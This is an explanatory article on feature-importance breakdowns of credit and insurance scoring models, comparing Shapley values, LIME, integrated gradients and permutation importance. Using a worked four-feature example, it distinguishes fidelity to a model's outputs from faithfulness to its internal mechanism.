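# Feature-importance breakdowns of scoring models: fidelity to outputs and faithfulness to the mechanism

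## Scoring models, breakdowns and the two standards

A scoring model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns a number, called a score. Banks use scoring models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, insurers use them to set premiums, and some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Each fact that goes into the model, such as a missed payment or the age of a person's oldest account, is called a feature. A feature-importance breakdown divides a single score among the features to show how much each contributed. A breakdown can accurately record how the score responds to its inputs without describing how the model works, though readers often take it for such a description.

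The credit score is the most familiar product of a scoring model. The guide *What is a credit score?* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of consumer lending, describes it as a prediction of credit behavior, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. Companies calculate it from the person's credit reports with a mathematical formula, usually based on bill-paying history, unpaid debt, the share of available credit in use, the age of the accounts and recent applications for new credit. The score affects whether a lender offers a mortgage or a card and at what interest rate, and it is also used in tenant screening and insurance. US lending rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), define a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes". Neither description limits how complicated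 the formula may be. It can be a short list of points that a clerk adds up by hand or a neural network with thousands of parameters. Breakdowns matter most for the neural network, because nobody can follow its calculation step by step.

### What a breakdown looks like

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, quotes a sample breakdown that an insurer might send to a customer. The breakdown attributes 40% of the influence on the premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. These figures add up to 90%, so 10% of the influence is unattributed. The breakdown also omits the other premium with which the customer's premium is compared.

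Some comparison is always there, whether or not the customer hears of it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that split a score into one number per feature. For a model *f*, a case *x* and a reference profile *r*, most of these methods look for numbers φ₁ to φ_d, one for each of the *d* features, such that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*).

The reference profile is the set of input values against which a case is compared. It might be all zeros, the population average, a case from the training data or, for a refused loan, an approved applicant. A driver with one accident looks expensive to insure compared with a driver with none but may look ordinary compared with the average driver, so the entry for driving history depends on which profile is used. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and that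 a breakdown is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it.

Most breakdowns of complex models are post-hoc, and many are model-agnostic. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* explains both terms. A post-hoc method is applied after training and leaves the model unchanged. (The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree.) A model-agnostic method alters some data, collects the model's outputs for the altered data and summarizes the changes, without examining the computation it is supposed to explain. Anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can do this, including an outsider with no access to the code, and the same procedure still works if the lender switches to another kind of model.

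Explanations can also be local, covering one case, or global, covering the whole model, usually through its average behavior over many cases. FICO, whose scores nearly all US lenders use, provides both. Its general weights are global: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and for the mix of credit types. The "score factors" that accompany an individual's score are local. The two can disagree about a given person. Payment history has the largest general weight, but it can hardly be what lowers the score of someone who has never missed a payment. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, their review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, that local breakdowns can also be aggregated into a global one. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, global explanations matter more to developers,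 validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to customers asking about a credit decision.

### A model with four features

A model small enough to check by hand makes these ideas easier to test. The one below adapts an example from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*:

score = 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

H stands for a short credit history, U for high utilization (the applicant is using much of the credit available), D for a past delinquency and Q for many recent inquiries by lenders. Each is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. A higher score is worse, unlike on the 300–850 scale, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above a threshold. A real model would also include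 a constant to set the general level of risk, but the formula omits it because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The numbers in the formula were chosen for easy arithmetic and are too large for real lending, since 9.5 points of log-odds multiply the odds of default by more than 13,000.

The applicant has all four problems and scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The reference profile, an approved applicant, has none of them and scores 0. A breakdown must divide the 9.5 points among the four features.

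Delinquency adds 3 points and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The other 4 points appear only when a short history and high utilization occur together, so correcting either one removes all 4. If each feature gets full credit for the points its own correction would remove, the credits add up to 13.5, which is 4 more than the 9.5 points being divided.

| Feature | Drop in the score if only this feature changes to its reference value | Shapley value |
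|---|---|---|
| Short history (H) | 4 | 2 |
| High utilization (U) | 4 | 2 |
| Delinquency (D) | 3 | 3 |
| Many inquiries (Q) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.5 |

The right-hand column shows a common solution, the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could switch from the reference profile to the applicant's values. It splits the joint 4 points evenly. The total is now correct, and short history and high utilization have moved from joint first to joint last in the ranking.

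### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is agreement between an explanation and the model's outputs. The Shapley breakdown has fidelity in that its entries sum to 9.5 and its entry for delinquency equals the drop in output when D changes to 0. It lacks fidelity for short history, where its entry is 2 but the corresponding drop is 4.

Fidelity is thus a matter of degree, and it depends on which outputs one checks. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen profiles. Someone who used the Shapley entries as a points table would get exactly the right score for the eight profiles that have both a short history and high utilization, or neither. For the other eight, which have only one of the two, the predicted score would be 2 points too high.

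An explanation is faithful if it matches the internal computation that produced the output. In the example, it has to match the steps the lender's program runs. The program might multiply H by U, as the formula does, or look up the applicant's profile in a table of sixteen stored scores.

Those two programs have different mechanisms, meaning the intermediate steps from input to output, but they are functionally equivalent because they return the same score for every profile. A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, and a given Shapley calculation will produce 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 for both.

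Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true of the model. A loan officer may readily accept a breakdown that ranks delinquency first, because missed payments are a familiar warning sign, and would probably accept it just as readily if the model ignored delinquency.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge's belief has legal consequences. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is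 wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Dembinsky and colleagues add that when an explanation looks strange, a person cannot tell by inspecting it whether the explanation or the model is faulty.

Authors use these words differently. Jacovi and Goldberg use them much as defined above, with faithfulness meaning that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process and fidelity meaning how well it mimics the model's decisions. Dembinsky and colleagues use fidelity for reflecting the model's "true reasoning", and Shanklin and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. It is safer to check what an author compared the explanation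 with than to rely on the word the author chose.

### What an accurate breakdown leaves open

If a breakdown adds up to the score and predicts how the score changes when the inputs change, what have we learned about how the model works?

Three statements can replace the four entries in the Shapley list: short history and high utilization together add 4 points, delinquency adds 3, and many inquiries add 2.5. These statements predict all sixteen scores without error, so their fidelity is perfect, and for many purposes they are all a person could want to know. But they fit the program that multiplies and the program that looks up a table equally well, so they can't show which one produced the scores. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar distinction for financial supervisors between why a model produced an output and how it arrived there.

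Which standard matters depends on how a person will use the answer. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs fidelity to how the score responds to one correction at a time. Shanklin and colleagues suppose that the lender's notice names the top two reasons in the Shapley ranking, which are delinquency and inquiries. If the utilization figure on the credit report is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting that entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named problems. The breakdown fails this applicant because it doesn't match the score's response to a single change, and the steps inside the program don't matter for this purpose.

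US law requires lenders to state their reasons for refusing credit, and a breakdown with good fidelity to the model's outputs can partly meet that need. It can also help developers identify a feature that the model should ignore but that is causing a bad prediction. It does not show where that feature enters the computation, so developers who plan to alter that step, instead of retraining the model or dropping the input, still have to find it.

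Auditors are in a similar position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize guidance for insurance supervisors under which auditors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. One reason is that an auditor may have to judge how a model will treat cases not yet submitted. Suppose the lender begins to record utilization as a fraction instead of a yes or no. For an applicant with a short history who is using half of the available credit, the program that multiplies adds 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2 points, but the lookup table has no row for this applicant. Perfect agreement on the sixteen original profiles would not have shown the auditor which behavior to expect.

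## How a breakdown is computed from changes to the input

Most breakdown methods query the scoring model with changed inputs and compare the scores. They differ in how many features they change together, how they turn the differences into one number per feature, and what value they substitute for the original. The applicant from the running example, who has all four problems and scores 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q = 9.5, shows how much these choices matter.

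### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method switches one feature to its reference value, leaves the others alone and records how far the score falls. Sarpong and Commey call this occlusion, a term from image recognition, where researchers cover part of a picture and see how the classifier's output changes. The applicant's drops, already worked out, are 4 points for a short history (H), 4 for high utilization (U), 3 for a delinquency (D) and 2.5 for many inquiries (Q). Correcting any one entry alone would lower the score by exactly that amount, but the four drops total 13.5 points, more than the 9.5 to be divided.

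With a different model, the drops can sum to less than the score. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. Suppose the lender adds a single 4-point penalty for a short history, high utilization or both. The applicant still scores 9.5, but correcting either one alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the penalty in place. The drops are now 0, 0, 3 and 2.5, which sum to 5.5. Anyone who read each 0 as "this doesn't matter" would miss the 4 points that correcting both would remove.

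### Changing features in sequence

The entries always add up if an analyst changes the features one at a time and never changes any of them back. The analyst starts from the reference profile, which scores 0, switches each feature in turn to the applicant's value, and credits it with the resulting change in the score. These changes take the score from 0 to 9.5, so the credits sum to 9.5. Staniak and Biecek's Break Down method works this way.

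When the features switch in the order short history (H), high utilization (U), delinquency (D) and inquiries (Q), the score starts at 0, stays at 0 after H, and rises to 4 after U, 7 after D and 9.5 after Q. Short history therefore gets 0 and high utilization gets 4. If U switches before H, those two amounts are swapped. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5 in any order.

An entry therefore measures what a feature adds once certain other features are in place, and the formula does not favor any order for adding them. A lender might prefer to talk about utilization, which a borrower can pay down, rather than the age of accounts. That lender could pick the order that gives utilization all 4 points, and the breakdown would still add up.

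### Averaging over orders: the Shapley value

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by using every order. Let *v*(*S*) be the score of a profile in which the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have their reference values. For *d* features, the entry for feature *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*d*!) · Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)],

where the sum runs over all *d*! orders and *P* is the set of features that switch before *i* in a given order.

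Four features can be switched in 4! = 24 orders. H adds 4 in the 12 orders where U switches first, and 0 in the other 12. Its average is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0)/24 = 2, and the same calculation gives 2 for U. Delinquency adds 3 in all 24 orders, and inquiries add 2.5. The entry of 2 for short history is an average of 0 and 4, and changing the history alone never moves this model's score by 2.

Much of the method's appeal comes from a theorem. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Interchangeable players must get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. A player's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of that player's shares in each.

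We can apply the proof that Sarpong and Commey outline to the example. In the term 4·H·U alone, D and Q add nothing, so they get 0. H and U get equal shares because they are interchangeable, and the shares must total 4, so each gets 2. The term 3·D gives 3 to D, and 2.5·Q gives 2.5 to Q. Adding the three results produces the breakdown. The general proof works because any rule that assigns a number to each set of features is a weighted sum of terms like these.

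Under the either-or penalty, whichever of H and U switches first adds 4 and the other adds 0, so the Shapley values are again 2 and 2. Applicants under the two rules would receive identical breakdowns, although correcting one entry removes the 4-point penalty under the joint rule and changes nothing under the either-or rule. The two models have different outputs, so the breakdown has lost information about the scores themselves, not only about the steps that produce them.

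An exact calculation requires scoring every combination of switched and unswitched features, which means 16 profiles for four features and more than a billion for thirty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Analysts can instead sample orders at random or use SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. One member, KernelSHAP, scores a sample of profiles and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. If it used every profile, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values. Another, TreeSHAP, computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees, but it needs access to the trees, so it is not model-agnostic.

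### Fitting a local imitation: LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the scoring model near one case. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate altered versions of the applicant. A string *z* of ones and zeros marks which features keep the applicant's values (1) and which take a replacement (0).
2. Submit each altered profile *x_z* to the model and record its score *f*(*x_z*).
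3. Give each profile a weight π(*z*), which is larger for profiles closer to the applicant.
4. Find the simple formula *g*, usually linear, that minimizes Σ π(*z*)·[*f*(*x_z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*), where Ω is a penalty on complicated formulas.
5. Report the coefficients of *g* as the breakdown.

The result depends on how quickly the weights fall as profiles differ more from the applicant's. Suppose the fit uses all sixteen profiles of the example, has no penalty, and multiplies a profile's weight by *w* for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The coefficients for H and U are then 4/(1 + *w*). With equal weights (*w* = 1) they are 2 each, as in the Shapley breakdown. With *w* = 1/3 they are 3 each, the same as delinquency. As *w* approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on the applicant's profile and the nearest ones, and the coefficients approach 4, the same value as when one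 feature is changed at a time. The coefficients for delinquency and inquiries are 3 and 2.5 for every *w*.

A LIME entry is thus a slope of the best linear approximation of the model within a neighborhood the analyst chose. The approximation may not match the score it is used to explain. With *w* = 1/3, it gives the applicant 9.25 instead of 9.5. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of approximation, but it uses weights that produce Shapley values and requires the approximation to match the model's scores for the applicant and the reference profile exactly.

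### Adding up slopes: integrated gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each measuring how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly. The slopes at an applicant's own profile can miss a feature that affected the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, so a breakdown based on slopes would give the input no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

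Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the reference profile *r* to the case *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*r* + α(*x* − *r*)) dα.

In the example, all four features rise together from 0 to 1. When they reach α, the slope of the score in H is 4·U = 4α. The integral of 4α from 0 to 1 is 2, so H gets 2. High utilization also gets 2, delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5. The entries always sum to the difference between the scores at the start and end of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues think this property matters most where people use the score as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features.

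Integrated gradients agree with the Shapley value here only because of the particular formula. The two methods differ if, for example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated gradients then give the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the case. The Shapley value gives ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

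Integrated gradients use the slopes of the model's output with respect to its inputs, so they work for the program that multiplies H by U but not for the lookup table, which has no entries between 0 and 1. The method doesn't use the model's intermediate computations, so two functionally equivalent models with slopes get the same breakdown. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance.

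Here are the methods side by side.

| Method | H | U | D | Q | Sum | What the entry for H measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | Drop in the score if only H changes |
| In sequence, H before U | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Rise when H switches and U has not |
| In sequence, U before H | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Rise when H switches and U already has |
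| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Average rise over 24 orders |
| LIME, weight cut to a third per change | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 11.5 | Slope of a linear imitation near the applicant |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | Slopes added up on the way from the reference |

All of these rows are correct. The values for H and U differ from row to row because the model combines those two features, and a list with one number per feature cannot record a combination.

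### Permutation importance measures something else

Permutation importance also yields one number per feature, and people easily mistake it for a contribution to a score. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace it to the statistician Leo Breiman, who proposed it in 2001. The analyst takes a set of past cases with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each person receives somebody else's value, and measures how much the model's error rises:

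importance of *j* = average error with column *j* shuffled − average error with the data intact.

Shuffling a feature's column gives a global measure of how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature. Unlike the other methods, it requires the true outcomes. If a model adds 3 points for a delinquency but delinquencies turn out to have no connection with default, shuffling that column will not make the predictions worse on average the way shuffling a useful feature would, even though the delinquency still adds 3 points to the applicant's score.

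Permutation importance also depends on how common a feature is. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that for a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance under squared error equals the average squared change in the output when the feature's column is shuffled. If the example is such a model, and one applicant in a hundred has a delinquency while one in two has many inquiries, the importance of delinquency is 3² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.18 and that of inquiries is 2.5² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1. Inquiries are then more than seventeen times as important, although delinquency lowers this applicant's score more. Because the changes are squared, the result does not show whether a feature raised or lowered anyone's score.

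### Choosing what to compare with

Every breakdown so far compares the applicant with someone who has none of the four problems. The lender could instead use an approved newcomer, whose only problem is a short history. The newcomer also scores 0, since a short history adds nothing to the score without high utilization. The Shapley breakdown is now 0 for short history, 4 for high utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. It still sums to 9.5, but high utilization has moved from joint last to first, although the model and the applicant are the same. Each breakdown is mathematically correct for its own comparison, and the choice of reference for a denial notice is partly a legal question.

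An analyst can compare the applicant with the population instead of with one person. If half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the others, the average score is 3.75, which is 5.75 points below this applicant's score. The Shapley values divide that difference into 1.5 points each for short history, high utilization and delinquency, and 1.25 for inquiries.

When an applicant is compared with an average, a rare value gets more credit than a common one. If only one applicant in a hundred had a delinquency, its entry would be 2.97 instead of 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, regard a similar result as a defect, because two features that play the same role in the formula and have the same value can receive different credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, answer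 that the result makes sense, because a value farther from its average does more to move the score away from the average score. Their answer seems right if the aim is to explain why this applicant differs from most applicants, but an applicant who wants to know how much a delinquency changes the score under the formula needs the figure of 3.

### Independent and conditional replacement

To compare an applicant with a population, the analyst holds some features at the applicant's values and fills in the rest from other people's data. This raises the harder problem of whether the filled-in values should be consistent with the applicant's.

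Consider an applicant aged 20. If the analyst fills in the age of the oldest account from the whole population, some of the resulting profiles will pair a 20-year-old with an account opened 30 years ago. If the analyst fills it in only from people aged 20, none will. Together with the fixed reference profile, that makes three definitions of *v*(*S*), the score when only the features in *S* count as present:

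- Fixed reference: *v*(*S*) = *f*(*x_S*, *r*_rest), with the remaining features at their reference values.
- Independent draws: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x_S*, *X*_rest)], the average score when the remaining features come from the population regardless of *x_S*. Other names for this are marginal and interventional.
- Conditional draws: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*], the average score among people who share the values *x_S*. Another name for this is observational.

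Independent and conditional draws give the same breakdown when the features are unrelated. Features in credit data are usually related, so whether a feature is assigned any importance can depend on the type of draw.

A two-input example shows why. Let *f* = *x*₁, so the model returns its first input and ignores its second. In the population, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and both are equally often +1 and −1, so each averages 0. The case to explain has both inputs at +1 and scores 1, which is 1 above the average score.

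| Features held at the case's values | *v* with independent draws | *v* with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only where *x*₂ alone is held fixed. With independent draws, *x*₁ is +1 or −1 at random, so the average output is 0. With conditional draws, anyone whose *x*₂ is +1 also has *x*₁ at +1, so the average output is 1.

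The breakdown averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. With independent draws, *x*₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and *x*₂ always adds 0, so the breakdown is 1 and 0. With conditional draws, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so the breakdown is ½ and ½, and *x*₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

### True to the model or true to the data

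Janzing and colleagues, who use the same example with values of 0 and 1, conclude that conditional draws are the wrong method. They rely on the distinction in causal theory between seeing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. An observer who sees that *x*₂ is +1 learns something about *x*₁, but setting *x*₂ to +1 does not change *x*₁. Since a breakdown is supposed to show what each input does to the output, they argue that the analyst should set inputs, which means using independent draws.

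Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. This addresses the possible objection that nobody can change a person's age and leave the rest of their history alone. A person's age and the age of their accounts may be linked in many ways, but the program accepts any combination of numbers, and the argument's only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output.

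Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws but approximated them with independent draws, because conditional ones are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was correct all along and warn other researchers against "improving" it.

They support the argument with experiments on linear models. In one, they picked four features at random from smartphone movement data, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They found that independent draws came closer than conditional draws to the known contributions. But they defined a feature's known contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent draws compute for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how far conditional draws can depart from that standard, but cannot show that the standard is right.

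Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on what the breakdown is for. They trained a linear model on US health survey data for 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to explain. It received credit only with conditional draws, because it varies with features that the model does use, and those features received less. Chen and colleagues see this as useful when a lender removes a protected characteristic from a model, because conditional draws can show that the remaining features still carry information about it.

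Two further experiments compare the approaches. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then changed as many as ten features to their averages, in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. As in the experiments of Janzing and colleagues, this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's Shapley value under independent draws is the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature moves to its average.

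The second experiment tested how well breakdowns could identify the genes behind a drug response, whether or not the model used them. Chen and colleagues used gene-activity measurements from patients with leukemia, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a response that depended on those 40. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of similar features and drop the rest. Conditional draws recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did, because they spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Independent draws did about as well when applied to a different linear model that spreads weight across similar genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

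Chen and colleagues call independent draws "true to the model" and conditional draws "true to the data", and recommend the former for most explanations of models. Independent draws are true to how the model's output responds when its inputs are set to different values, which is fidelity and not faithfulness. For example, a program that computes (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 reads both inputs, but *x*₂ cancels out. Independent draws still give 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, because the function is *x*₁.

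### Cases that cannot exist

The main objection to independent draws is that they make the model score people who could not exist. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, and extend the objection to SHAP. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's scores for them are extrapolations.

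Hooker and Mentch measured this error in a simulation where the outcome depended on ten features through a known linear formula. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1. The first two were strongly correlated, and the rest were independent. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks on 2,000 cases, repeated this 50 times, and ranked the features by permutation importance. For both kinds of model, the two correlated features ranked above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. For linear models, the rankings were correct in both cases, because a linear model keeps the same slope where there are no data.

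A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends only on *x*₁, but *x*₂ is strongly correlated with *x*₁, so hardly any cases combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Where there are data, the forest's predictions follow *x*₁. For combinations with almost no data, each tree predicts an average taken from one populated region or another, so the predictions also vary with *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ creates many of these rare combinations, which makes *x*₂ appear important even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

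The forest does respond to *x*₂ in the empty corners, so the shuffled column correctly describes the forest as a function. But it is a poor guide to what drives predictions for real cases, and a worse one to what drives the outcome. On the same grounds, the best reply available to Janzing and colleagues' side is that an impossible input is a legitimate test of a program, just as an engineer may test a bridge with a load that no traffic would produce. This reply suits a developer who wants to know everything the program might do. It is less useful to an applicant, whose own score may not depend on the behavior the test uncovered.

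In the two-feature example, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the population, so a model that returns *x*₁ and a model that returns *x*₂ agree on every case that can occur. Conditional draws give both models the same breakdown, ½ for each feature. Independent draws give 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second, but only by submitting profiles in which the two features differ. When features are perfectly linked, a method can determine which one the model uses only by submitting cases that cannot occur.

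The remedies change the question in other ways. One option Hooker and Mentch recommend is to remove the feature and retrain the model. This shows whether a new model could perform well without the feature, which is useful but does not describe the model that scored the applicant. Borgonovo and colleagues keep the original model and restrict the shuffling so that new values stay consistent with a person's other features. They prove that if the features are related by a Gaussian copula, the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. They say the result measures the information in a feature that the other features do not contain. In the two-feature model, *x*₁ contains no such information, so restricted shuffling would give it an importance of 0 even though it is the only input the model uses. They judge their methods by how well they identify the variables that generated the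 data, which tests truth to the data.

Conditional draws also require the analyst to estimate how the missing features are distributed for each combination of known ones, and few real people may share an applicant's exact values. Sundararajan and Najmi found the resulting breakdowns highly sensitive to sparse data. The estimate is itself a model, and any errors in it end up in the breakdown of the lender's model.

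*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which the analyst states how the features influence one another in the world and then works out how setting one feature would change the others. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, setting *x*₂ to +1 makes *x*₁ equal +1 too, and the breakdown is ½ and ½. If a third factor causes both, setting *x*₂ does not change *x*₁, and the breakdown is 1 and 0. This gives the analyst a principled reason for choosing between the two answers, but it requires knowing the causes, which is difficult for most features on a credit report.

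Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional draws, a debate that *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described as ongoing. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional draws, argues that a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that fixed references and independent draws put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Sarpong and Commey, however, report that independent draws are the default for tabular data, such as credit files, and that conditional draws are discussed when features are inherently linked. They also note that KernelSHAP uses independent draws by default, while TreeSHAP offers a version of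 each. In their checklist for published studies, they therefore ask authors to state both the reference and the replacement rule.

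## What can be proved about explanations computed from outputs

To compute a breakdown, an analyst chooses a reference profile, a replacement rule and a way of averaging, and each choice changes the result. One limit holds regardless of these choices and can be proved in a few lines.

### The query-only argument

Suppose an analyst learns about a model only by submitting profiles and reading the scores. The analyst applies the same procedure to two programs that return the same score for every profile, using the same settings, reference data and random numbers for both.

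The analyst knows nothing about either program at the start, so the first profile is the same for both. Both programs return the same score for it. The choice of the second profile can depend only on that score, so the second profile is also the same, and so is every later one. The analyst therefore ends up with identical lists of profiles and scores, and computes identical breakdowns.

More queries or a cleverer procedure would not help. The programs don't even have to agree everywhere, only on the profiles the analyst submits.

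Explanations computed from outputs lose information about how a program reaches its result. In the running example, one program computes the joint penalty as 4·H·U, while another computes it as 2(H + U) − 2|H − U|, where |H − U| is the gap between the two values.

| H | U | Product H·U | Score, first program | Sum H + U | Gap | Score, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
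| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The first program checks whether both problems are present. The second adds 2 points for each problem and subtracts those points if the applicant has only one. In both programs, each feature has a Shapley value of 2, and changing either feature alone lowers the output by 4. Their outputs still match if the lender records utilization as a fraction. They differ only if both features become fractions. When each is one half, the first program returns 1 and the second returns 2.

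The argument also applies to tests of explanations. Shanklin and colleagues put many published measures of faithfulness into a common form, in which a measure can use only the model's scores for the case and the comparison profiles. Any such measure gives an explanation the same grade for both programs, even if the explanation is true of the first and false of the second, as "it multiplies H by U" is.

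An analyst who has other information, such as the code or a record of how the lender built the model, escapes the argument.

### Methods that ignore the implementation, and methods that don't

Sundararajan and colleagues require every attribution method to satisfy implementation invariance, which means giving identical breakdowns for networks that compute the same function. They give two reasons. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't include how the network computes the output. Second, a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different starting points can produce different parameters for the same function. They think this difference should not change the explanation.

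The requirement is still standard. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that a new method meets it, provided the comparison holds the rest of the setup fixed, including the causal assumptions.

The slopes in integrated gradients can be estimated from outputs alone. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-Like Explanation Under a Black-Box Setting*, do this by adding random noise to inputs on the line from the reference to the case and observing how the scores vary. They prove that with enough queries the entries still add up to the difference in score and satisfy implementation invariance.

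Invariance can fail in software where a function has a sharp corner and therefore no slope. A third program might return 4·H if H is less than U, and 4·U otherwise. Its output matches the second program's for all numbers, including fractions. The corner lies where H equals U, which is the case all along the line from the reference profile to the applicant. Software that takes the slope of |H − U| there to be 0 would report 2 for H and 2 for U in the second program, but 0 for H and 4 for U in the third.

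Some methods depend on the implementation by design. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) start from a network's output and pass credit back, layer by layer, to the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

*f* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁) − 1 − max(0, *x*₂))

*g* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − max(0, *x*₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages, but this makes no difference when *x*₁ is at least 1, and both return 0 when *x*₁ is below 1. They are therefore functionally equivalent. Both return 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the reference (0, 0).

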